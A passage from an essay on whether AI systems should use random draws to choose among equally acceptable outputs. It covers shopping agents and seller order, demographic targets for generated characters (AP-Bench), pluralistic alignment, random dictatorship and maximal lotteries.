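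These models are more than a year old, and newer tests suggest that position now matters mostly when little else affects the choice. *A Cue's Hidden Price* (2026) found that models nearly always took the first product listed when prices were equal. But for models that were sensitive to price, being first was worth at most 3.2% of the price, so a slightly larger discount on another product would cancel the advantage. For two cheaper models, being first was worth more than 80%. Wadi and Ma (2026), in *Does Rank Still Matter?*, found that position affected the final selection mainly in models set to reason less.

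In the terms of *Picking and Choosing*, the price-sensitive agents choose when they have a reason and otherwise pick whatever comes first. Whether that is fair to sellers depends on who sets the order. If the shop shuffles its list for every customer, an agent that always takes the first of several equal products is running an equal lottery. If the order is fixed, one seller gets every sale. Shops also sell the top positions, so the order isn't a natural lottery in Saunders's sense, where nobody can predict where the goods will fall. Affonso (2026), in *Vertical tacit collusion in AI-mediated markets*, simulated a shop with six sellers and an agent biased towards the top of the list. When the shop factored sellers' payments into its ranking, the worst seller's share of sales rose from 5.5% to 18.6%.

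#### Do sellers have claims?

It isn't clear that anyone owes the losing sellers a chance. A shopper who buys the nearest stapler hasn't wronged the other manufacturers, and an agent that buys one for the shopper is only acting on the shopper's behalf. Sellers' claims look weaker than those of job applicants, who at least answered an invitation to compete. But a developer whose model makes purchases for millions of people has much more power over sellers than any shopper does, and it may owe them the kind of impartiality that a council owes families applying for school places.

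A draw between equally good products may be a good idea even if sellers have no claims. Stone argues that lotteries keep bad reasons out of a decision, and here a draw prevents payments for position from deciding the sale. Hadfield and Koh (2025) also explain in *An Economy of AI Agents* that agents' mistakes about what people want needn't distort prices in a large market, provided that the mistakes are independent and cancel out on average. Mistakes that come from a habit shared by every copy of an agent aren't independent, whereas separate draws are independent by design. The customer loses nothing by the draw if the products are equally good. If one of them is better or cheaper, the agent should buy that one.

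Weighted draws are riskier here because somebody has to estimate the weights, and sellers will try to influence them. *The User Asks, Platforms Compete* (Hong, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) simulates an agent that asks several shopping platforms for suggestions and ranks the answers. A third of the platforms exaggerated their product descriptions, and those platforms took 73–78% of the top places. Their share fell to 36–41% when the agent kept a record of whether each platform's earlier descriptions had proved accurate. A lottery weighted by how good each product sounds would give exaggerated products better odds.

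From a seller's point of view, though, so many draws together are hardly a lottery. If an agent makes a million purchases and gives eight equally good staplers equal odds each time, each seller can expect 125,000 sales, give or take about 700. Every seller gets a share of the sales rather than just a chance at one. The draws are a convenient way to divide a million sales among the sellers, which couldn't be done with a single sale. The same is true of a million pictures of CEOs.

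### People who don't exist

When an image generator draws an invented CEO, nobody wins the image as a seller wins a sale, or competes to appear in it as an actor or stock-photo model competes for work. If anyone has a claim here, it must be someone other than a competitor for the part. There are at least three ways to understand the complaint of a woman who finds that an image generator always draws CEOs as men.

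She may be saying that she has a claim of her own. It can't be a claim to the picture, which wouldn't show her even if it showed a woman. A model that draws women 40% of the time also doesn't give her a 40% chance of anything, so Broome's idea that a chance partly satisfies a claim doesn't apply. Perhaps the developer owes her equal respect, which means not treating women as unfit to be CEOs. That claim is plausible, but the developer can respect everyone at once, whether it uses a lottery, a figure seen from behind or a fixed rotation. On this view, fairness permits a lottery but doesn't require one.

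Or she may be speaking for women as a group, who have an interest in not being erased. If every generated CEO is a man, people who see the pictures may come to think that women don't run companies. It is debatable whether a group can have claims in Broome's sense, since he thinks of claims as owed to particular people. Even if it can, this interest concerns many pictures, which can be divided among groups. The group needs actual appearances, and random draws will provide them in the long run, but less reliably in small numbers. If a group has a 5% chance of appearing in each picture, it will be missing from a batch of ten about 60% of the time. A generator that kept count could guarantee the group its share, so the lottery is useful mainly where nobody is keeping count, as when thousands of people each ask for a single picture.

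The third possibility is that the pictures do harm, whether or not anyone has a claim to appear in them. Suppose that employers who keep seeing pictures of male CEOs become less willing to promote women. The women they pass over have a claim to the promotions, and the pictures matter only because of their effects. This seems to me the most convincing version of the complaint, because it doesn't depend on anyone having a claim to the picture itself. It also gives the least support to lotteries. If always showing a woman would do most to weaken the stereotype, the developer has a reason to do that and no reason to draw lots.

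The three readings differ most clearly when it is bad to be depicted. Suppose a user asks for a picture of a burglar, and a picture of one from group A does three units of harm to that group, because people already associate it with crime, while a picture of one from group B does one unit of harm to B. People sometimes allocate burdens by lot, as in a military draft, and equal odds would be a natural choice if all that mattered was giving both groups the same chance. But equal odds would do an average of 1.5 units of harm to A and 0.5 to B. To make the harms equal, the generator would have to draw A a quarter of the time and B the rest, which gives each group 0.75. To minimize total harm, it would never draw A, at least until people had come to associate burglary with B because of its pictures. The generator might avoid the problem by drawing the burglar in a mask and gloves, so that viewers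 can't tell which group the burglar belongs to.

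## What the odds should be: population shares or equal shares

A generator that picks an invented CEO's gender at random needs odds for each gender. It could make half of the CEOs women, or a third, roughly the share among real American chief executives. Philosophers have argued about a similar choice since the 1970s, using the case of a rescuer who can save either five people or one other person, all with equal claims.

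In *Should the Numbers Count?* (1977), Taurek wrote that he would toss a coin to decide whether to save one person or five others, which gives each of the six a 50% chance. He denied that harms to different people add up to something worse, because nobody suffers five broken arms when five people each break one. He would still have tossed the coin with fifty people on one side. The philosopher Derek Parfit replied that more people count for more precisely because each of them counts equally.

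Another philosopher, Frances Kamm, proposed odds proportional to the size of each group, 5/6 and 1/6. Jens Timmermann's version produces these odds by having the rescuer draw one of the six names from a hat, save that person, and then save everyone else in the same place. Broome rejects proportional odds and the other procedures that Kamm defended. He would save the five, even though he considers the coin toss fairer.

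| What the rescuer does | Chance for each of the five | Chance for the one | Average lives saved | Equivalent rule for pictures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tosses a coin | 1/2 | 1/2 | 3 | Equal weighting |
| Draws one of six names | 5/6 | 1/6 | 4.3 | Frequency matching |
| Saves the five | 1 | 0 | 5 | Best guess |

Equal weighting gives every category of person the same odds of appearing in a picture, however common the category is. Frequency matching gives each category odds equal to its share of some population. The share could be of people who hold an opinion or of users who want a certain output, but for pictures of people, the population is usually residents or workers. The best guess always produces the most common category.

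The coin treats the six people equally by giving them the same chance of rescue. The hat also treats them equally in one way, since each person gets one ticket, but someone in the group of five is also rescued if any of the other four tickets is drawn. Adams (2020), in *The Disrespectfulness of Weighted Survival Lotteries*, argues that proportional odds fail to show everyone equal respect. Saunders (2009) defends them as fair in *A defence of weighted lotteries in life saving cases*.

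In *Saving People and Flipping Coins*, Bradley describes a difficult case for tossing a coin. The Joker has three hostages and will divide them at random into a pair and a single person. Batman, who believes in giving groups equal chances, must say which group to save. Before the split, each hostage has a 1/2 chance of surviving if Batman tosses a coin, a 5/9 chance if he draws a hostage's name and saves that person's group, and a 2/3 chance if he simply saves the pair. Saving the pair is therefore better for every hostage, and it gives them all the same chance.

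This works only because the Joker divides the hostages at random. People aren't assigned to ethnic groups at random, so if the generator always draws CEOs as members of the majority, people in a minority can't take comfort in having had a chance to be in the larger group. Neither could the black child at the school that always admitted the white one.

### Groups that overlap

In these cases each person belongs to only one group. In *Weighing Up Weighted Lotteries*, Vong (2020) pointed out that when groups overlap, it may be impossible to give everyone an equal chance. In one of Vong's examples, a rescuer can save only one of four couples: A and B, A and C, D and E, or D and F. A survives if either of A's couples is chosen, so A and B have the same chance only if the couple A and C has no chance, which leaves C with none. Vong suggests giving each couple a 1/4 chance, which gives A and D a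 1/2 chance each and everyone else a 1/4 chance.

When groups share members, a smaller group can get better odds than a larger one. In *Absolute Fairness and Weighted Lotteries*, Tank, Wendler and Carstensen-Mainka (2024) imagine six people and a rescuer who can save either any three of the first four or the other two. If each person has equal influence on the draw, the pair gets a 2/6 chance. The remaining 4/6 is split among four possible trios, so each trio gets 1/6.

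Hausman (2022), in *Constrained Fairness in Distribution*, found that the odds can also depend on which options someone lists. Suppose the rescuer can save A, B and C together, or C and D together. If the odds are proportional to group size, these options get 3/5 and 2/5. If someone also lists two pointless options, saving only A and B or only B and C, the odds become 3/9 for the group of three and 2/9 for each pair. If a pointless option wins, the rescuer will save all three of A, B and C anyway. The longer list therefore raises A's and B's chances from 3/5 to 7/9 and lowers D's from 2/5 to 2/9, although the rescuer can't save anyone new.

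Hausman calls this kind of result implausible and doubts that any single formula can balance equal chances against the number of people who benefit. He would let the balance depend on what is being distributed. The rescuer should favour a much larger group when distributing a life-saving medicine, but equal treatment may matter more for seats at a presidential inauguration.

Pictures of people raise the same difficulties, because everyone has a gender, an age and an ethnicity, and some people belong to more than one ethnic group. A generator could draw each attribute separately, but then it may get the combinations wrong. If half the doctors in the pictures are women and a fifth are Asian, separate draws make a tenth of them Asian women, whatever the true share is. Someone also has to decide whether to count people who belong to two ethnic groups as half in each or as a separate category.

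### The missing target

Zheng and colleagues list several possible standards for how often an invented CEO in the United States should be a woman: 33.0%, the share among current chief executives; 49.8%, the share among residents; or 50%, under equal weighting. There might also be no right share. The six models they tested produced 77% to 100% women, above all three figures. But neither the characters nor the population data determine which figure to use, which Zheng and colleagues call the missing-target problem.

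The standard definitions of fairness in machine learning don't solve it. Zheng and colleagues go through thirteen of them, such as equal error rates for different groups, and find that they apply to decisions about real people, whereas an invented CEO hasn't applied for anything. To get from population data to a target, they argue, an evaluator has to make four commitments:

- What the outputs distribute, and for what purpose. In their own case it is the possibility of appearing in a role, in a picture of present-day society, and each output counts as one character.
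- Whose representation counts. People have what Zheng and colleagues call representational standing if including or excluding them matters for that purpose.
- How much weight each of these people gets.
- Which categories and statistics to use to turn the weights into numbers.

They give standing to the residents of the place in the prompt. They interpret "a CEO in the United States" as referring to US society as a whole, with the job describing the character rather than limiting that society to people who are already CEOs. They give each resident equal weight because they see no reason to do otherwise. The target for each category is therefore its share of the population, whether the character is a CEO or a cleaner.

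Workforce shares need a separate defence. The figure of 33.0% may be accurate, but it is the combined result of schooling, promotions, discrimination and much else, and it doesn't separate the causes that should affect a picture of a CEO from those that shouldn't. An evaluator who adopts it as a target is therefore committed to reproducing the current effect of all of them. Zheng and colleagues accept this aim for a simulation of the workforce or a historical reconstruction, as long as the evaluator states and defends it.

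Population figures also depend on history, since borders and migration determine who lives in a country. Zheng and colleagues acknowledge this and say their choice rests on a premise that others may reject. A user who asks for "a CEO in the United States" may well mean someone typical of American CEOs, and the wording is equally consistent with that reading. The relevant population might also be the people who will see the picture, or those who speak the language of the prompt. In a preliminary test with one model, 68% of the characters were women for English prompts and 43% for Chinese prompts.

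### Counting people or counting categories

Imagine a town of 100 people in three groups of 70, 20 and 10. These are the shares of pictures that each group would get:

| Rule | Group of 70 | Group of 20 | Group of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frequency matching | 70% | 20% | 10% |
| Equal weighting | 33.3% | 33.3% | 33.3% |
| Equal weighting, largest group split in two | 50% | 25% | 25% |
| Best guess | 100% | 0% | 0% |

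Under equal weighting, if we divide each group's share of the pictures among its members, someone in the largest group gets 1/210 of the pictures and someone in the smallest gets 1/30, seven times as much. Frequency matching gives everyone 1/100.

Equal weighting also depends on where the categories begin and end. If a statistician divides the group of 70 into two groups of 35, there are four categories with a quarter of the pictures each. The people in the original large group now get half of the pictures instead of a third, although the population hasn't changed. As with Hausman's pointless options, changing the list changes the odds. The best guess has the same problem. If the statistician divides the 70 into four groups of 17 or 18, the group of 20 becomes the most common category and gets every picture. Frequency matching avoids this problem because the shares of the groups split from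 the 70 always add up to 70%.

This can happen with real categories. In *Multi-Axis Max@K Reinforcement Learning for Representative Diversity in Text-to-Image Generation*, Onoda, Parmas and colleagues (2026) train image generators towards equal shares of people who look White, Black, Asian, Indian or Latino. "Asian" here means East or Southeast Asian, and "Indian" means South Asian. These two categories have a combined target of 40%. Merging them would lower that target to 25% and raise the targets for White, Black and Latino people from 20% to 25% each.

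But dividing the pictures among a group's members assumes that each person benefits less when more people share a picture. In the rescue, saving the five gives each of them a whole life, and pictures may sometimes work the same way. A girl who sees a doctor who looks like her doesn't benefit any less because other girls see the same picture. In that case, equal weighting is the rule that treats the townspeople equally, because each has a one-in-three chance that the next picture will show someone from their own group. With frequency matching, the chance is 70% for people in the largest group and 10% for people in the smallest.

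So equal weighting and frequency matching can both be defended as treating people equally, just as the coin and the hat can. Frequency matching assumes that a group's members divide a picture of the group among themselves, while equal weighting assumes that each member gets it in full. Under equal weighting, the split into two groups of 35 should affect the odds only if the two groups think of themselves as separate. Whoever sets equal odds therefore has to know which groups people identify with, and a census doesn't necessarily record that.

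### How far models are from these targets

Zheng and colleagues built a test called AP-Bench to compare models with their population targets. Six models (Kimi K3, Qwen3.7-Max, GPT-5.6, Llama 4 Maverick, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 5) wrote 51,840 short stories and character sketches in English about doctors, nurses, engineers, teachers, CEOs and cleaners in 12 places. Half of the prompts left the character's identity open, while the rest told the model to state the character's gender, race or ethnicity, religion and sexual orientation without specifying what these should be.

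The researchers measured the distance between a model's shares $q$ and the target shares $p$ with the Jensen–Shannon divergence. If $m$ is the average of the two distributions, the divergence is

$$\frac{1}{2}\sum_a q_a \log_2\frac{q_a}{m_a} + \frac{1}{2}\sum_a p_a \log_2\frac{p_a}{m_a}$$

where the sums run over the categories $a$. It is 0 if the shares are identical and 1 if the model and the target have no category in common. For example, a model that makes every American CEO a woman would score 0.31 against the population target and 0.46 against the workforce.

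When the models had to state the characters' identities, their scores ranged from 0.508 for Gemini 3.5 Flash to 0.606 for Qwen3.7-Max. These scores average the results for race or ethnicity, religion and sexual orientation, and leave out gender. A model that matched the targets exactly would still score about 0.03 because the number of samples is limited. On average, between 64% and 72% of the characters would have to change category for the shares to match the targets.

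Sexual orientation contributed most, with scores from 0.776 to 0.933, compared with 0.231 to 0.344 for religion. In the places where the researchers could score it, surveys found that between 94% and 98% of people are straight, so scores this high are possible only if the models rarely made their characters straight. The models therefore greatly overrepresented minorities, at least for this attribute.

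The prompt may partly explain that, since an instruction to state a character's sexual orientation could suggest that it should be something unusual. When the prompt didn't ask for these details, the models rarely mentioned race, religion or sexual orientation. The headline scores therefore reflect what models write when they are told to specify an identity, and may not apply to ordinary requests.

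Zheng and colleagues then kept the same outputs and replaced the population targets with equal shares. The overall scores fell only slightly, to between 0.462 and 0.558, but individual scores changed substantially in both directions. For each combination of attribute, place, role and format, the score changed by an average of 0.279 to 0.355, depending on the model. With a maximum acceptable score of 0.1, 0.2 or 0.3, the swap would have changed whether between 12.8% and 40.0% of these combinations passed. When the researchers tried mixtures of the two targets, every model scored best with a mixture that was 60% to 70% equal shares.

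Switching from population to workforce targets affects different jobs in opposite ways. If a model makes every nurse and every engineer a woman, the switch brings its output closer to the target for nurses, most of whom are women, and further from the target for engineers. In the American stories, when only gender was compared, the switch changed the score for a job by 0.14 to 0.17 on average.

Zheng and colleagues don't use their scores to judge whether a model is fair. That would require assuming that unfairness is distance from the right target, and they haven't shown that their target is the only defensible one. A model could also match every target and still write demeaning stories about some of the groups.

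### The case for each rule

Workforce shares make the most sense when people will use the pictures to learn what a profession is like. Suppose a newspaper asks for 30 pictures of American CEOs for an article about who runs the country's companies. If half the pictures show women, readers may conclude that the gender gap has closed. A researcher who simulates a survey of engineers also needs characters that resemble real engineers. The argument for workforce shares is weaker for a single picture, which can't show a share of 33%, and for a children's book, where few readers would take the pictures as evidence about the labour market.

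Population shares are easier to defend when a request names a place and a job but no purpose. They count every resident once, they don't change when someone splits a category, and they don't make women rarer among CEOs than among nurses. Their main drawback is that small groups rarely appear. Jewish people are 0.48% of the population of England and Wales, so a generator that matched the population would produce a Jewish character about once in every 208 stories, and many readers would never come across one.

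Equal shares are best for making sure each group appears. If a group has probability $q$ of appearing in one picture, it appears at least once in a batch of $k$ pictures with probability $1-(1-q)^k$. Onoda and colleagues prove that the sum of these probabilities over all the groups is highest when the groups have equal odds, for any batch of two or more pictures. In a batch of three pictures from the imaginary town, frequency matching would show 1.7 groups on average and equal weighting 2.1.

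Their training method, MultiMaxPO, rewards an image generator for this kind of coverage. It raised their Fairness Score, which runs from 0 to 1, by 0.22 to 0.36 for the image model Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium and by 0.07 to 0.19 for another, FLUX.1-dev. But this score defines fairness as equal shares, so a generator that matched the town's population perfectly would get only 0.45. The coverage argument also supports equal odds less than it seems to, because a system that makes three pictures at once could simply show one person from each group.

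#### Correcting past exclusion

Equal shares give small groups more pictures than their numbers would, which may also appeal to people who want to make up for past exclusion. But small groups aren't always the ones that society excluded. According to the census figures in AP-Bench, 81.7% of South Africans are Black African and 7.3% are White. Equal weighting over the census's four main groups would give each 25% of the pictures, which would be a perverse remedy for apartheid because it would cut the Black share and raise the White share.

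Anyone proposing a corrective target therefore has to say which groups it is meant to help. Zheng and colleagues describe a type of target that multiplies each group's population share by a weight, then rescales the results to total 100%. If the smallest group in the town gets a weight of 3 and the others keep a weight of 1, the shares become 58.3%, 16.7% and 25%. Choosing 3 rather than 2 or 5 needs a more specific justification than the general idea that diversity is valuable. Evidence of harm might help, as might asking the people concerned.

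Another option is a visibility floor, a minimum share for certain groups. This prevents a group from vanishing without making its size irrelevant, but it also requires deciding how high the floor is and whose shares shrink to meet it. Suppose every group in the town must get at least 20% of the pictures. The smallest group needs another 10 percentage points. If the other two give up these points in proportion to their size, the 20% group falls to 17.8%, below the floor. Taking all 10 points from the largest group gives shares of 60%, 20% and 20%. The floor must also be low if there are many groups, since a 10% floor for each of ten groups would give equal weighting.

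Zheng and colleagues prefer to measure the distance from population shares first and decide on a correction separately. If a group makes up 10% of the population and 30% of a model's characters, a reader can't tell from those figures whether the model is following a corrective policy or overproducing the group by accident. This is a good reason to publish the population comparison alongside any corrective target, but it doesn't show that population shares are the better target.

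### Letting users set the target

If people disagree about the target, a system could let each user choose it. *Who Defines Fairness?* describes an image system in which users can ask for equal shares, enter their own, or have a language model look up statistics for the job. For the last option, the system records the shares, the sources and the language model's confidence in them. One record for "doctor" lists 55.2% White, 19.7% Asian, 5.8% Black and 19.3% other, with a confidence of 0.82. Anyone with access to the record can compare the pictures with the target, which is impossible when a company adjusts its model without saying how.

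Its designers don't claim to identify the correct target or to prevent users from setting a biased one. A user could specify that every doctor should have light skin, and the system would count a batch of light-skinned doctors as a perfect match.

Many users will also never set a target, so the system needs a default. In the designers' experiments, the default was worldwide statistics where the language model could find them and equal shares of six skin types where it couldn't. So a request for a doctor could get workforce shares, while a request for a smiling person got equal shares, because statistics exist for doctors and not for smiling people. Whether statistics exist has nothing to do with who ought to appear in the pictures. Targets drawn from statistics also usually concern race or ethnicity, whereas the designers measure skin tone, so meeting such a target doesn't guarantee any particular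 mix of skin tones.

Rounding can also exclude small groups from small batches. The system multiplies each group's share by the number of pictures and rounds to whole numbers. If someone in the imaginary town chooses population shares and asks for four pictures, the three groups should get 2.8, 0.8 and 0.4 of them, which round to 3, 1 and 0. At these shares, the smallest group will never appear in a batch of four, no matter how many people ask for one. Four independent random draws at the same odds would include the group in about 34% of batches and give it 10% of all pictures in the long run.

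## Random draws over contested answers

Sometimes the acceptable outputs are different opinions. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (Wu and Bodhwani, 2026), a survey of 70 works on how models deal with disagreement, gives an invented example in which the residents of a city ask a model whether the city should have more car-free streets. Half of them want many more, 30% want more with exemptions, and 20% want to keep things as they are. Reasonable people hold all three views, so all three answers belong to the acceptable set. The model could draw one of them at random for each person who asks, with probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20%.

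### Three forms of pluralism

Sorensen, Moore and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, define three ways for a model to represent people's different views:

- **Overton pluralism:** the model gives every reasonable answer, for instance by combining them in a single response. An answer is reasonable if there is suggestive but inconclusive evidence for it, or if a significant part of the population agrees with it. The name comes from the Overton window, the range of policies that the public finds acceptable at a given time. For the streets question, the response would describe all three positions.
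- **Steerable pluralism:** the model answers faithfully from whatever perspective someone specifies. A user could ask for the answer that puts access for people with limited mobility first.
- **Distributional pluralism:** the model is as likely to give each answer as a chosen population is. For the streets question, it would follow the 50/30/20 split.

Only distributional pluralism calls for random draws. Sorensen and colleagues recommend it mainly for simulating a population, as when a researcher who wants a realistic spread of answers tests a questionnaire on a model before paying for real respondents. A resident who wants advice about car-free streets isn't studying the other residents, so giving that person a random answer needs a different justification.

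Someone also has to choose the population, and Sorensen and colleagues ask whose views a general chatbot like ChatGPT should match. A model may also match a population's overall views perfectly and still be wrong about the groups within it. In another of Wu and Bodhwani's examples, 80% of one group and 20% of an equally large group prefer option A. A model that swaps the two percentages still gets the overall share of 50% right.

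### How closely models match opinion surveys

Researchers often measure the mismatch by total variation distance, the fraction of the model's answers that would have to change for their distribution to match people's. If people are split 60/40 and a model always gives the majority answer, the distance is 0.4.

Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, had GPT-4o, now an old model, answer 100 American survey questions as 100 different people. The distance between the pooled answers and the real results was 0.46. It fell to 0.22 when the researchers instead asked the model what share of people would give each answer. The model's answers as any one person varied little, and in a test that repeated each combination of person and question 50 times, 57% of the combinations produced the same answer every time.

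Post-training seems to be part of the cause. *Emulate or Estimate?* (Grief-Albert, Bo et al., 2026) compared three base models with their post-trained versions on 59 survey questions about economics. When the models played respondents, the average distance was 0.25 to 0.27 for the base models and 0.37 to 0.46 for the post-trained ones. The post-trained models also made social groups differ about twice as much as they really do. They were generally better than the base models at stating the shares. Claude Opus 4.6, tested only on that task, did best, with an average distance of 0.14.

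The base models' results are less impressive than they look, because giving all four options equal shares would have scored 0.27. But they clearly beat equal shares on a measure that penalizes near misses less than answers at the wrong end of the scale. *Post-training makes large language models less human-like* (2026) found the same advantage for base models over their post-trained versions more widely, in almost every direct comparison.

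Developers can also train a model on survey results. In *Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties*, Jo (2026) did this with a small Llama model and reduced its average error on new questions from 0.22 to 0.13, measured by a distance that accounts for the order of the answers. The best single temperature setting reduced it only to 0.17. But when Jo trained the model to match popular answers from the game show *Family Feud*, it lost some of its ability to write creatively.

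Matching is harder when no survey has asked the question. *Demographic Pluralism* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) builds demographic groups from public statistics, has a model write several perspectives for each group, and averages the resulting predictions. This reduced the error by 8% to 26% compared with an earlier method, but the Jensen–Shannon distance (the square root of the divergence used for AP-Bench) was still about 0.24 to 0.33. Weighting all groups equally worked slightly better than weighting them by size, but this was partly because the predictions were worse for the larger groups, so the result doesn't support equal weighting on grounds of fairness.

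So the odds for a new question would be rough. A developer who still wanted to use them should probably have the model output each answer's share and use other software to make the draw, since models are worse at randomly choosing answers at given odds than at describing those odds.

### Drawing one voter

Political theorists have considered a similar procedure. Amar (1984), in *Choosing Representatives by Lottery Voting*, imagines an election in which everyone votes as usual, but an official then draws a single ballot and the candidate on it wins. If 60% of people vote for A, A has a 60% chance of winning. This rule is usually called random dictatorship, because one randomly drawn voter decides for everybody. It is frequency matching applied to opinions, and it works like drawing one of the six names from a hat in the rescue case.

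Saunders (2010), in *Democracy, Political Equality, and Majority Rule*, defends deciding a vote by drawing one ballot at random as democratic and egalitarian, since every voter has the same chance of deciding the result. The rule also gives voters no reason to lie, because a ballot affects the result only if it is drawn, and in that case the voter wants their real favourite on it.

But drawing one person's favourite at random can miss a good compromise. Suppose 100 people each have a different favourite, worth 1 to them and nothing to anyone else, and a compromise is worth 0.9 to everyone. Nobody ranks the compromise first, so the draw never selects it. The average benefit is 0.01 instead of 0.9, and it shrinks as the group grows. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026), which studies voting rules for training models, proves that the worst-case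 loss from this method, known as random dictatorship, has no upper limit.

Saunders doesn't recommend random dictatorship for every vote. If 60% of people are in the majority on each issue, but they are different people each time, the average person gets their way 60% of the time under majority rule. Random dictatorship would reduce that to 52% (0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4). It becomes attractive when the same 40% lose every vote, because it raises their chance of winning each one from zero to 40%.

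Amar would use lottery voting only to elect legislators. If 2% of voters support eccentrics, about one in fifty legislators will be eccentric, which does little harm, but an eccentric governor could paralyse the state. A model that answers a million people by lot produces something like a legislature, because each view gets its share of the answers. But each user sees only one answer, much as a state has only one governor, and no debate takes place between the different views as it would in a legislature.

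Amar also rejects drawing lots on individual bills, because the losers could propose the same bill again the next day. A chatbot user who wants the minority answer can likewise repeat the question in seconds. With 60/40 odds, someone who asks three times has a 78% chance of getting that answer at least once.

### Drawing lots only when there is no majority winner

A maximal lottery is a different voting rule, which uses chance only if no option beats every other option in a head-to-head majority vote. Let $M_{ij}$ be the number of voters who prefer option $i$ to option $j$, minus the number who prefer $j$ to $i$. A lottery that gives each option $i$ the probability $p_i$ is maximal if, for every other lottery $q$,

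$$\sum_{i,j} p_i M_{ij} q_j \geq 0$$

This means that if we draw one option from $p$ and another from any lottery $q$ and show both to a random voter, the voter must be at least as likely to prefer the option from $p$ as the one from $q$.

If 100 voters split 60/40 between two options, the majority option leads by 20 votes. A lottery that gives the minority option probability $x$ has an expected margin of $-20x$ against the majority option. This is negative unless $x$ is zero, so the maximal lottery always selects the majority option.

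Majorities can also form a cycle. Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues (2025), in *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery*, give an example with three people choosing a colour:

| | Ana | Bob | Carla |
|---|---|---|---|
| First choice | Red | Green | Blue |
| Second choice | Blue | Red | Green |
| Third choice | Green | Blue | Red |

Red beats blue, blue beats green, and green beats red, each by two votes to one. A maximal lottery must not lose to any single colour. To avoid losing to red, it must select green, which beats red, at least as often as blue, which loses to red. Similarly, it must select red at least as often as green to avoid losing to blue, and blue at least as often as red to avoid losing to green. All three conditions hold only if each colour has a probability of one third.

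Random dictatorship also gives each colour a one-third chance here, but the two rules usually disagree. Suppose 45 people share Ana's ranking, 25 share Bob's and 30 share Carla's. Red now beats blue by 40 votes, blue beats green by 50, and green beats red by 10.

| Voters | Random dictatorship | Maximal lottery |
|---|---|---|
| 60/40 split | 60%, 40% | 100%, 0% |
| 51/49 split | 51%, 49% | 100%, 0% |
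| Equal three-way cycle | 33% each | 33% each |
| Uneven cycle: red, green, blue | 45%, 25%, 30% | 50%, 40%, 10% |

In the uneven cycle, more people put blue first than put green first, yet blue gets only a 10% chance because it loses heavily to red. The odds in a maximal lottery therefore don't measure the share of people who hold each view.

Kim, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond RLHF and NLHF*, object that a maximal lottery is too sensitive to tiny differences. If support for an option rises from just below 50% to just above it, its probability jumps from zero to one. They would prefer odds closer to each answer's share of support, but random dictatorship isn't possible with the data that developers usually collect, in which people compare two answers at a time. For example, if half of a population ranks three answers A, B, C and the other half ranks them C, B, A, every pair is tied.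 The same is true if half rank them B, A, C and half C, A, B. Random dictatorship would never give B in the first population and would give it half the time in the second, but the comparisons are the same in both. Kim and colleagues' own method works out which shares are consistent with the comparisons and bases the odds on those. It also has a setting that moves the odds towards the majority winner.

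#### The colour experiments

Maura-Rivero and colleagues want developers to replace standard preference training with methods that approximate a maximal lottery. They tested the idea by asking Gemma 2 2B, a small open model, for its favourite colour out of red, green and blue. For each experiment, they invented a population and generated 2,048 comparisons, each time drawing a person and a pair of colours and recording which colour the person preferred. They trained one copy of the model in the standard way and another with a method in which the model competes against itself.

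With the three-way cycle, the copy with standard training gave green every time, while the other copy gave each colour about a third of the time. The three colours win equally many comparisons, so the comparisons provide no reason to favour any of them. But small accidents in training leave one colour with a slightly higher reward, which causes default collapse onto an answer that lacks even a slight majority.

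In another experiment, two out of five people ranked the colours red, green, blue, and the other three ranked them blue, red, green. A majority put blue first, but standard training produced red almost every time. Standard training effectively scores each colour by how many comparisons it wins, which gives red seven points, blue six and green two. When the researchers removed green, which nobody had put first, standard training switched to blue. The lottery method produced blue almost every time in both cases.

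These experiments used invented voters and one-word answers, so they show how the two training methods behave rather than what people want from a chatbot. They also give little support to the hope that lotteries will let minorities be heard. The lottery method never produced red, which two of the voters liked best. A maximal lottery breaks deadlocks but, unlike random dictatorship, does not give every view a chance.

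How often a deadlock arises depends on whose preferences are counted. *Robust AI Evaluation through Maximal Lotteries* (2026) analyses comparison data in which the English part has an outright winner, while the Spanish part requires a mixture.

### Fringe views

A draw weighted by how many people hold each opinion will sometimes give a user an extreme answer. If 4% of people hold some hateful view, a million draws will produce it about 40,000 times. Sorensen and colleagues suggest limiting the draw to answers within a window of reasonableness.

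Saunders makes similar proposals for voting. He argues that the trouble with racist parties is the injustice of their policies, which would be no better if a majority supported them. Before the draw, courts could therefore strike out options that violate people's rights. He also suggests excluding options with less than, say, 10% support. If four views have 60%, 30%, 6% and 4% support, this rule leaves the first two with chances of 67% and 33%. Amar's threshold of 1%, which he intended to stop people from voting for themselves, would keep all four.

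These are good replies, but a popularity threshold is a poor substitute for judging the views. It would remove a careful proposal that few people have heard of and keep a cruel one with 15% support. Without the threshold, a developer has to decide which views are reasonable, and that decision may be more controversial than the choice of odds.

### Shares of belief and the probability of truth

If 30% of people believe something false, a model that answers in proportion to people's beliefs will give 30% of its users a false answer. A claim may be certainly true or certainly false however many people believe it. Saunders therefore excludes purely factual disputes, such as how tall Everest is or whether one person shot another, from voting by lot.

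Opinions can be evidence about facts, but a random ballot discards most of that evidence. Suppose 101 people answer a yes-or-no question independently, and each has a 60% chance of being right. The majority will be right about 98% of the time, while a randomly drawn person will be right only 60% of the time. This is an instance of Condorcet's jury theorem. Majority voting doesn't help when most people share the same mistake, and other evidence should then override the vote.

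A model also should not draw its answers at random when it knows the true probabilities. *Express Your Doubts* (Wagner and Abend, 2026) uses the example of a biased coin. If the coin lands heads 60% of the time, someone who always predicts heads will be right 60% of the time, while someone who randomly predicts heads 60% of the time and tails 40% of the time will be right only 52% of the time. The model should therefore give its best guess to a user who wants a prediction, and the 60% figure to a user who wants to know how uncertain that prediction is.

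Wagner and Abend add that the probability that a model produces a word need not match the facts or people's beliefs. Language models tend to describe bananas as green, for instance, presumably because people seldom write that a banana is yellow. Wagner and Abend recommend having a model state probabilities in its answer rather than inferring them from its output distribution.

Many contested questions are partly factual. Whether car-free streets reduce traffic accidents is a matter for evidence, while how much weight to give drivers' convenience is largely a matter of values. Any draw should be confined to the question of values. Saunders admits the line between facts and values is blurred, and he thinks questions of justice also have right and wrong answers. A lottery is easiest to defend when people have conflicting interests and each side can reasonably want its own option.

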